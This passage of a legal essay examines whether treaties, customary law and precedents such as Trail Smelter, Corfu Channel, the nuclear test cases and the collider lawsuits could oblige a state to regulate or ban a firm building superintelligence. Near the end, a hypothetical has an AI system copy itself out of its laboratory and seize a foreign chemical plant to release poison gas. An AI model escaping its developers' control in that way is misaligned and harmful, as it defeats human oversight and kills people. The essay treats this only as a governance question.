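Laws in force are good evidence of practice because they show what a government requires. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes how several such laws treat the most advanced models. South Korea uses several criteria to identify high-performance systems, including a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ computing operations for training. China has a technical framework with a special tier for systems of about that size, and the European Union imposes extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

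None of these measures prohibits building a more capable system. A government that tells a developer to test its model before release assumes that the developer may build it. The EU's AI Act does ban systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, but Druzin and colleagues point out that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction.

Statements by presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can also be evidence, since they speak for their states. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text of an appeal that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. None came from the United States or China.

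The leaders declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that its development and use must comply with international law. State B could quote both statements, but it would have trouble turning them into a ban because the signatories went on to propose future rules. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and the reporting of serious incidents, and they urged UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The demand that AI comply with international law also does not specify what that law requires.

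Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway went a little further in Paris on 9 November. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies also signed, but only the governments' signatures count as state practice. The declaration is poor evidence for a ban on building advanced AI, because it opens by reaffirming a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available.

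The United States, a specially affected state, opposed even the idea of international control. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI, and that he would not stifle its growth. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

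It is less certain that the speech would make the United States a persistent objector. A persistent objector has to oppose a legal rule while it is emerging, and Trump was rejecting a political arrangement that does not yet exist. The United States could easily object if such a rule began to form. Trump also proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which shows how little agreement there is on what a ban on superintelligence would cover.

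Other speakers' statements support State B's case somewhat more. President Lula of Brazil warned against developing technologies without rules, transparency or ethical boundaries, and called for the regulation of AI. President Macron wanted states to be able to audit the models they use, but he also said a global race to develop frontier models was under way and France intended to join it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI's risks, but he represents an organisation, so his speech is not state practice.

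China is more open than the United States to international institutions. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, it became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI in July 2025. That proposal does not amount to accepting a ban on the technology, and Chinese companies continue to build frontier systems under Chinese law. China's position therefore does little to support a ban, although its willingness to discuss international rules makes it less likely to become a persistent objector.

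*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. These countries' silence cannot fairly count as agreement, particularly since no state has asked them to respond to a legal ban.

The bills before the US Congress carry little legal weight. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which GCSP reports would set a computing threshold for the most powerful systems. A draft by two members of the House is not the practice of the United States, and by early December Congress had enacted none of the major frontier AI proposals before it. A statute would count as practice, but it would be evidence of *opinio juris* only if Congress passed it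 believing that international law required it, and legislators usually act for domestic reasons.

Open letters are not state practice, even when prominent people sign them. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes that Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen joined leading AI scientists in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in autumn 2025. All three had held senior positions in Washington, but none was speaking for the United States. Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits on the technology, up to a ban. They are closer to power, but a group of lawmakers cannot commit its parliament or its state.

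AI executives and campaigners cannot create customary law, but their warnings may still matter to State B as evidence of what State A's government knew about the danger. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted the president's speech with the plans of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he had rejected. They briefed the Security Council the next day. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by demanding that every country stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself.

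Customary international law does not ban building superintelligence, and there is little sign that such a ban is forming. In 1996 the ICJ could at least cite a long series of resolutions in which most states had called the use of nuclear weapons illegal. No comparable group of governments has said that building superintelligence is illegal. The closest they have come to a common position is that states should have frontier models tested and keep them under human control. This is mostly a policy aim for now, because few governments have said that international law already requires it.

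### The Council of Europe convention

Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for uses of AI systems that it considers incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

This obliges a state to consider a ban, so a state that considered one carefully and decided against it would have complied. Under the provision, each party also decides which uses are incompatible with those values. Druzin and colleagues quote the convention's explanatory report, according to which the drafters kept the principles highly general so that parties could apply them flexibly.

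State B faces a further obstacle because Article 16(4) concerns the use of AI systems, not their development. Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. State B could argue that training a dangerous system could interfere in this way, but the drafters plainly meant to exclude most laboratory work. The convention also does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

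The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by autumn 2025. A state that has only signed must avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but it does not have to carry out Article 16(4). China, one of the two countries that matter most, has not signed, so the convention would not bind it.

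### What a treaty would have to add

Those who want a ban generally write as though states still have to create one. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed, given technology leaders' own warnings. Stauffacher recommends negotiating a binding instrument limited to extreme risks, including loss of human control over frontier systems. It would cover only models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He also thinks most countries will refuse to join unless they get access to the technology in return. Miotti wants each member state to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory, and would let members use export controls or sanctions against outsiders who try to develop it.

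The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has the most detailed prohibition. It includes a general promise not to develop superintelligence and would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of South Korea's reference point. It would also require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and restrict research that could make dangerous systems easier to build. The limits are deliberately set far below superintelligence because nobody knows exactly how much computing power it would take.

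Under such a rule, State B could establish a breach by showing that L had exceeded the limit, even if the resulting model turned out to be harmless. It would not have to prove that L's work was dangerous or that State A had been careless. Customary law is unlikely to supply such a precise rule, because it develops from what states already do, and the leading AI states allow much larger training runs. If State A stayed out of the treaty, State B would therefore still have to rely on general international law.

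## How international law has treated other dangerous research

Governments and private citizens have objected to dangerous research before, and State B could learn from the results. In 1972, states agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons. Lawyers later looked for rules that China might have broken if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its nuclear tests, and in 2008 private citizens asked several courts to stop a particle collider that they thought might destroy the Earth.

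### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited bacteriological warfare but left states free to develop and stockpile the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, extended the prohibition to these activities. Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

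The Biological Weapons Convention applies a test of type, quantity and purpose, as Tuzmukhamedov (2021) explains in an introductory note for the UN's legal library. It has no list of forbidden germs. A state laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine. But if it grows tonnes of anthrax, more than any vaccine programme could need, the state is in breach even if the anthrax never leaves the building. International law can therefore make it wrongful to build something, even if no one has used it and it has caused no harm.

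The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) forbids development but does not mention research. *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a set of University of Bradford lecture slides, quotes British drafts from 1969 and 1970 that would have obliged states not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at prohibited production. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the treaty, later suggested that the parties should declare research subject to the same condition as development. He conceded that it was unclear when a line of research would become unlawful, but thought the change would at least shift the burden of proof to the researcher.

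The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention applied its purpose test to experiments in 1991, when they agreed that releasing harmful pathogens in the open air is inconsistent with Article I if the experiment has no peaceful justification. In 2006 they reaffirmed that Article I covers all scientific developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that it therefore covers pathogens designed with AI, because the test depends on purpose, not technology.

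State A would breach the Convention if it used Company L's model to design a biological weapon. It would not breach Article I merely because L sells a general-purpose model that a customer could misuse for that purpose. But Article IV also requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory, including by private groups. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, warns that AI and automation have made dangerous pathogens easier to design, and that small laboratories can now do work that once required a state's resources. If L's model gave substantial help to people trying to develop biological weapons and State A knew it, State B could argue that Article IV required State A to make L install safeguards. This is one of the few cases in which a treaty in force plausibly obliges a government to regulate a frontier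 developer. But the obligation would cover only safeguards against this misuse, and L could keep building more capable systems once it had installed them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of backing biological weapons programmes in Ukraine and asked the Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the Convention's first two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the true cause was not officially acknowledged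 until 1992.

Bijl and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the difficulty of proving malicious intent. They propose grading laboratories on what auditors can observe, such as unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, poor staff vetting or a refusal to accept audits. The worst grade could justify a formal investigation without proof of malicious intent. A similar scheme might suit AI developers, whose intentions are usually commercial and whose safety practices vary widely. The grading scheme is still only a proposal, and the auditors it would need do not exist even for biology.

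### COVID-19 and the laboratory question

The COVID-19 pandemic led lawyers to ask what a state would owe if peaceful research went wrong. Shoham (2025), a former Israeli intelligence analyst, notes that by 2025 the White House had stated on its website that the virus leaked from a laboratory in China. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where it came from. Even if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the leak would probably not have breached Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as long as the researchers were studying coronaviruses for peaceful purposes and in reasonable quantities.

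Most of China's accusers relied on the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind 196 states. According to an essay in Lawfare, the two main provisions are Article 6, which requires a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency, and Article 7, which requires it to share information about unexpected events of this kind. The Congressional Research Service (2020) summarised the critics' argument that fuller compliance would have contained the virus better. James Kraska, a professor of international law, thought China might owe trillions of dollars. But these provisions regulate what a government reports and not laboratory experiments, so whether a state has broken them does not depend on whether the outbreak began in a cave, a market or a laboratory.

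Other lawyers turned to the customary duty to prevent harm. Legal Planet's *International Liability for Harm* (2020) extended the reasoning of *Corfu Channel*, which held Albania responsible for not warning ships about mines in its waters, to a government that does not warn others of an epidemic. *China's State Responsibility for the Global Spread of COVID-19* (2020), published by the Indian think tank ORF, was more doubtful, because the leading water disputes involved a project planned by an upstream state, such as a dam, that directly affected its neighbour, and a naturally occurring virus involves no such project. If the virus came from a laboratory, the laboratory's work would be the relevant activity, and the argument would depend on what precautions China should have required.

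In *The Framework in Public International Law for Determining the Responsibility*, Lapres (2021) wrote that states accusing China over COVID-19 would have to prove either that a Chinese state agency, such as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had wilfully or negligently created the virus or put it into circulation, or that China had acted improperly in planning for or managing the epidemic. The accusing states would then have to answer for their own lack of preparation. A state institute's conduct would be much easier to attribute to the state than Company L's.

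No international court has ruled on whether China is legally responsible for the COVID-19 pandemic. David Fidler, a specialist in global health law, doubted in Just Security that China owed compensation, partly because states have not generally brought such claims over the spread of disease. Any state could be the source of the next outbreak, which gives them all a reason to avoid setting that precedent. FPRI's *Pursuing Politics Through Legal Means* (2020) explained that claimants in American courts faced the rule that one state's courts do not usually judge another state. Missouri did win a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, after China declined to take part. But the only claim that survived was that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, so the judgment did not address the virus's origin.

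If L had a serious accident and State A concealed it, State B could not accuse State A of breaching an AI equivalent of Article 6, because no such treaty exists. States have mostly restricted risky virology through their own policies. The United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed in 2017. In May 2025 it cut off federal money for such work in China and other countries it considers to have inadequate oversight. It could stop paying for the experiments without showing that international law forbade them.

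### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, runs the Large Hadron Collider under the French-Swiss border. The collider smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier laboratory had reached. Before it started up in September 2008, critics including the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth.

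Several people sued to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that a Swiss court dismissed one action because CERN has immunity under a treaty with Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the United States, which had helped to fund the collider, should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor accepted that the scientific debate concerned people other than physicists, but found American involvement too slight for the law to require an impact statement.

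In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit to stop the collider at CERN. It held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue, and added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it. An order against the American government would therefore not have stopped the collider.

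The fullest reasoning came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010). The complainant, a German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, believed that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press the organisation to keep the collider's energy at levels that older machines had already used, at least until experiments had refuted her warning. Two lower courts had rejected her request for an urgent order.

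Three judges declined to hear her complaint, but they described the state's duty in quite demanding terms. The Court derived a duty to protect people against dangers that others create from the right to life in the German constitution. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers the duty. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that outcome must be practically impossible given the state of science and technology. Where experts discuss a comprehensible route to such harm, or cannot fully rule one out, the authorities must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself taking part in the risky conduct, it must stop.

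The complainant failed because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. The Court required her to engage with the evidence against her theory and to argue at an adequate technical level. She relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined. She also could not meet her burden by demanding that the government disprove her warning. The judges reasoned that allowing this would let anyone block any research by inventing a disaster tailored to it. The size of the feared disaster did not relieve her of this burden, because a state must respond to the scale of a harm only once someone has substantiated the warning.

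The judges contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power stations. In those cases everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. In hers, the dispute was about whether the collider was dangerous. The courts could check whether the government had assessed that risk responsibly, but they could not replace its judgment with their own. The government could rely on established science, and most physicists regarded the disaster scenarios as refuted. The Court left open whether Germany had any duty to protect its citizens from an international organisation to which it belonged.

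The decision concerned the German constitution, so it could not bind State A, but it indicates how a careful court might treat the claim that superintelligence threatens everyone. That claim would have a better chance than the one about black holes did, because the warnings are not isolated. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey does not explain how the catastrophe would happen, so a complainant would still have to set out the steps and answer the objections.

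Under the German reasoning, State A's duties would also depend on whether Company L is a private firm or a national project. If L is a private firm, State A would have to take suitable precautions, which could fall well short of a ban. If L is a national project, State A would be taking part in the risky conduct and might have to stop it. In either case, a government that had studied the danger seriously and concluded that it was negligible would have a defence, because the judges left disputes between experts largely to the executive.

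It therefore matters who carries out the study. Johnson shows how CERN's assurances grew stronger as they rose through the organisation. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose work supported the 2008 safety case, found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. CERN's safety group reported this as no conceivable danger, and a senior committee then ruled out any possibility of danger. CERN also changed its grounds. In 2003 it had relied on a theory that small black holes evaporate, but by 2008, after a leading physicist had questioned the theory, it relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays and certain dense stars. Its conclusion was very probably right, but the people who wanted to run the experiment had organised the assessment, as AI developers often do for their own systems.

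The collider reached record energies on 30 March 2010, three weeks after the German court published its order, and no disaster followed. John Ellis, a CERN physicist, had suggested that running the machine was the best way to end the argument. Johnson objected that in some of the feared scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for a very long time, so a quiet start would prove little. State A would face a similar objection if it pointed out that none of L's earlier models had caused a disaster, because the critics fear more capable systems.

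### The hydrogen bomb test of 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls and onto a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

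The *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles the following year. Emanuel Margolis argued that the tests violated the freedom of the high seas by closing large areas to ships and fishermen, and that they broke American duties to the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered as a UN trust territory. Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei replied that states had always had to accommodate one another's uses of the sea, and that temporarily closing a remote stretch of ocean was a reasonable way for the United States to defend itself and its allies.

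No court had to choose between them. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting legal liability, and Japan took the money in full settlement of its claims. The fishermen and the tuna trade received some compensation. The Marshall Islanders had petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council in 1954 to stop the tests, but the Council only recommended precautions, and the United States went on testing in the islands until 1958.

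A government whose AI developer had caused harm abroad might well prefer the same kind of settlement. State B would be paid but would gain no precedent to use against L's next project.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

France began testing nuclear weapons above Mururoa Atoll in French Polynesia in 1966. Many states had signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but France had not joined. Australia and New Zealand therefore relied mainly on general international law when they took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973. Australia argued that atmospheric tests had become unlawful for every state, that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on and above the high seas. France said the fallout was too slight to be dangerous,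 denied that the Court had jurisdiction, and refused to appear.

In June 1973 the Court, by eight votes to six, told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued. It had found only that the evidence did not exclude the possibility that the fallout was harmful. Judge Ignacio-Pinto of Dahomey (now Benin) dissented, warning that Australia's argument came close to forbidding states any risky activity on their own territory, which would let other states intervene preventively in their affairs. State A would probably raise the same objection against State B.

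France kept testing in 1973 and 1974. French leaders announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere, and in December 1974 the Court held by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France. Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they wanted, so the Court saw nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether atmospheric testing breached customary law. Judge Petrén, who voted with the majority, doubted that a customary ban existed, given how many states had tested or had not objected to tests.

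State B might gain more from a promise by State A than from a court judgment. If State A's president publicly promised that no company in the country would train a system beyond some limit, and clearly meant to be bound, the promise would be enforceable under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases. Breaking it would be wrongful even without a treaty. Vague assurances about safety would not be enough.

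The undertaking would have to cover the activity in dispute. In June 1995 President Chirac announced a new series of tests, this time underground. New Zealand returned to the Court under a clause in the 1974 judgment that let it request a re-examination if the basis of the judgment were affected. It argued that France had to assess the environmental effects beforehand and show that the tests would do no harm. The Court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three because the 1974 case had been about atmospheric tests. France carried out six tests, stopped in January 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

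### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these disputes produced a rule against scientific inquiry as such. The nuclear test bans come closest, because they prohibit the explosions they cover for any purpose, and so rule out a whole method of experiment. But states may still design warheads and simulate explosions on computers. Test bans work partly because other countries can detect a blast from far away. A training run is much harder to detect from abroad, so a limit on its size, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would depend on monitoring the chips.

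The purpose test of the Biological Weapons Convention would do little to restrain Company L, because selling a useful product is a peaceful purpose. If critics are right, superintelligence would be dangerous even if its makers meant well, because nobody could control it. There is also no clear line between civilian and military versions of a general-purpose model, since the same system can help a hospital find flaws in its software and help an intelligence service exploit them. A limit based on quantity would be no easier to apply. Experts can estimate how much anthrax a vaccine programme needs, but State A could always argue that a more capable model would cure more diseases.

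A rule based on effects has the opposite weakness. Fallout crosses borders, and scientists can measure it after every test. L's training run leaves nothing measurable in State B, so State B would have to argue from risk. Opponents of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, must do the same before anyone deploys it. The collider's opponents also had to argue from risk, but physicists could answer them with evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have been causing high-energy collisions for billions of years. There is no such natural record for superintelligent systems, so State A could not offer State B the same reassurance.

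## Whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm reaches AI development

A government that fears harm from activity in another country usually relies on the duty to prevent harm. This customary rule requires a state to use due diligence to keep activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm beyond its borders. No government seriously denies that the duty exists for pollution. The duty is State B's best claim in customary law, because State B would not have to prove that international law bans L's work or that the work counts as State A's own. But it would have to persuade a court that a rule judges developed for smoke, mines and river water also applies to software.

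### From shipyards to greenhouse gases

During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to capture or destroy more than sixty Union merchant vessels. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain agreed to let arbitrators judge it by a rule that neutral states must use due diligence to stop anyone from fitting out warships on their territory against a friendly power. In 1872 the arbitrators found that Britain had failed to do so and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships. They also held that a neutral's diligence should be in proportion to the risk that its failure creates for others.

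In both this dispute and State B's complaint about L, a private firm was building something dangerous and its government did not stop it in time. But Britain had accepted the rule by treaty, while insisting in the same treaty that the rule had not been law when the ship sailed. The *Alabama* was also plainly a warship, whereas L can say that its models are for writing software and answering customers' questions.

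Ridings (2025) traced the duty to sovereignty in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European government lawyers. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive authority over its territory brings an obligation to protect other states' rights there. Courts and arbitrators used the idea to protect foreigners and diplomats before they applied it to pollution.

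The pollution case, *Trail Smelter*, concerned a privately owned lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. The injury had to be serious, and the complaining state had to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and told Canada to make sure the company's conduct met Canada's international obligations.

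UNIDIR restates the Trail Smelter ruling as a general prohibition on causing significant injury to another state or to people in it, and many lawyers now read it that way. But the tribunal's sentence was about injury from fumes, and Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the earlier damage. The award is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than its fame suggests.

The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 concerned two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing more than forty sailors. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania knew of them because Albania watched the strait closely and its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelaying. The Court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for anyone else. State B would want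 the same allowance because it cannot see inside L's data centres.

The Court also said that Albania's duty to warn the ships rested on the principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This wording is the main reason to think that the duty might cover AI, because it does not mention the environment or physical damage.

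In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court applied the duty to industrial regulation. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. A Finnish company had built one of the mills and was running it. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that may have significant effects across a border, particularly on a shared resource. Uruguay had breached a river treaty by failing to notify the joint river commission before it authorised the mills. But Argentina had not proved that the working mill polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open.

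### The climate opinion of July 2025

The climate case began in 2019 with a campaign by law students from Pacific island countries. Vanuatu took it up, and in March 2023 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions and what the legal consequences are if they fail. Nearly a hundred states spoke at the hearings in December 2024, and the court delivered a unanimous opinion in July 2025. Unlike a judgment, an advisory opinion is not binding, but it is strong evidence of what the law is.

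The Court confirmed that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system. States must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm so far as possible, according to a passage quoted in the University of Auckland's summary. The Court called the standard of due diligence for climate change stringent.

The Court's treatment of private companies helps State B most. The Court explained that the wrongful act is the breach of the state's duty to protect the climate, rather than the emission of greenhouse gases as such. As Ridings reports, a state may therefore be responsible if it fails to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. If the duty applies to AI, State B can likewise complain that State A failed to regulate L, without attributing L's training runs to State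 A.

In *Interlinkages between Human Rights, Climate Action and Due Diligence Obligations of States*, Subedi thinks the climate opinion turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard, and expects states to pass the resulting obligations on to businesses. One of these already affects AI developers, because their data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and the opinion covers the emissions from a training run. But State A could make L run entirely on solar power without making L's models any safer.

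### What State B would have to prove

The International Law Commission set out the duty in detail in its 2001 Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. States have not turned these articles into a treaty, nor the Articles on State Responsibility, which the Commission adopted the same year. The Articles on Prevention apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, so State B can accept that L is free to build its system and still argue that State A must control the risk. State A could not answer this claim by appealing to the *Lotus* presumption, because State B has identified a rule.

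The activity must be under State A's jurisdiction or control. That is easy to prove if L trains its models in State A. If L rents a data centre in State C instead, the duty falls first on State C, because the Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. State A would still regulate L's headquarters and staff, so State B would have reason to complain to both governments.

There must also be a foreseeable risk. Under the Articles on Prevention, risk includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a society of senior international lawyers, used a similar definition in a resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction, and included long-term effects. This definition helps State B because a low probability of disaster is enough, and even people who fear superintelligence disagree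 about how probable a disaster is. It is harder to say how much evidence State B needs before any harm has occurred.

The Commission expected states to keep finding out which activities are dangerous, though not to answer for consequences that nobody could foresee. State A therefore could not use its own refusal to investigate as a defence. Oyarzábal adds that the more technologically capable a state is, the more it ought to know. A country that hosts leading AI developers and can test their models before release, as the United States can under its voluntary scheme, would find it difficult to plead ignorance.

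The Commission set the threshold for significant harm fairly low. The harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. The harm from a chatbot that gives State B's citizens bad tax advice probably falls below this threshold, while deaths caused by a system that escapes human control are clearly above it.

The argument would mostly be about due diligence. Ridings says that the standard depends on the available scientific information, relevant international rules and standards, and the state's capabilities. A rich country with a large AI industry therefore has to do more than a poor one. A post on a Columbia Law School blog points out that courts must judge diligence case by case but can identify a general standard from the overall character of a risk. State B would argue that the risk of human extinction calls for a stringent standard, as climate change did. State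 A would reply that the ICJ had decades of agreed climate science to rely on. Ridings also notes that the courts did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

Few binding standards exist for frontier AI, which makes it easier for State A to claim it has been diligent enough. But in its climate opinion the Court also took non-binding standards into account. The political statements, which do little to prove a customary ban, could therefore be more useful in showing what diligence requires. When the leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026 called for mandatory testing before deployment, they were describing what they think a responsible government should require. If enough states adopt such rules, State A's voluntary scheme will look less reasonable.

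Applied to AI, the Commission's Articles and *Pulp Mills* suggest that State A should require authorisation for the most dangerous training runs and an independent assessment before each one. It should then inspect developers, make them protect their models against theft, and be able to halt a run. It should also notify the states likely to be affected, consult them if they object, and warn them at once in an emergency.

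If consultations fail, the Articles on Prevention still allow State A to authorise the activity, provided it takes State B's interests into account, so State B has no veto. The factors for balancing the two states' interests include the activity's benefits, the cost of prevention, and the standards State B applies to comparable activities of its own. State A would cite the medicines and economic growth it expects from L's models. State B could improve its position by regulating strictly at home, which would be a small burden if it has no frontier developers.

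State B might answer that if nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, testing and inspection will not prevent the disaster, and the only appropriate measure is to refuse L permission to build one. This is the most plausible way to derive a prohibition from the duty to prevent harm. But it requires State B to prove that the risk is both grave and unmanageable, and the prohibition would last only until someone found an adequate method of control. For now, the duty gives much stronger support to a claim that State A must regulate L than to a claim that it must shut L down.

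### Whether the harm has to be physical

The Articles on Prevention cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission explained in its commentary that it left out the effects of monetary, social and economic policies to keep the topic manageable. It required a physical link between the activity and the cross-border harm. The harm can be to people, property or the environment.

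The Commission illustrated the link with a stockpile of weapons. Someone has to decide to fire the weapons, so their use in war is not a consequence of storing them. But stored explosives can blow up by accident, and that risk comes from the nature of the materials.

Loss of control over an AI system seems closer to the accidental explosion. Suppose one of L's systems copies itself out of the laboratory, takes control of a chemical plant in State B and releases a toxic gas that kills people there. The deaths are certainly physical harm. State A would argue that L's activity consisted of computation, which has no physical property that could kill anyone abroad, and that the gas came from State B's own plant. State B would reply that the ability to act without its makers' permission was as much a property of the system as explosiveness is of dynamite.

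The purpose of the duty supports State B. It would be strange if State A had to worry about fumes from L's generators but could ignore a system capable of poisoning a foreign city. The wording favours State A, because the Commission plainly had factories and dams in mind. But the Commission used the phrase "physical consequences" to limit its own project, and it expressly left other rules of international law unaffected. A court could therefore find that customary law covers the gas release even if the Articles on Prevention do not.

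A cyberattack is harder to classify. If L's system shuts down a power station and damages its turbines, State B has suffered physical harm. If the system copies State B's tax records, it may have caused serious harm without physical damage. The weapons example is also harder if a criminal uses L's model to carry out the attack, because the criminal separately decided to misuse it. State B would have a stronger claim if State A knew that L was supplying the model to such people and did nothing.

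Economic collapse almost certainly falls outside the duty. L's models might put half of State B's clerks out of work, or cause such a boom in State A that investors abandon State B's currency. The Commission meant to exclude effects like these. States often harm one another's economies by raising interest rates or inventing better products, and they do not accept that they must assess and consult each time. State B would have a claim only if the system also violated one of State B's rights, for instance by sabotaging its central bank's computers, and that claim would be about the cyberattack.

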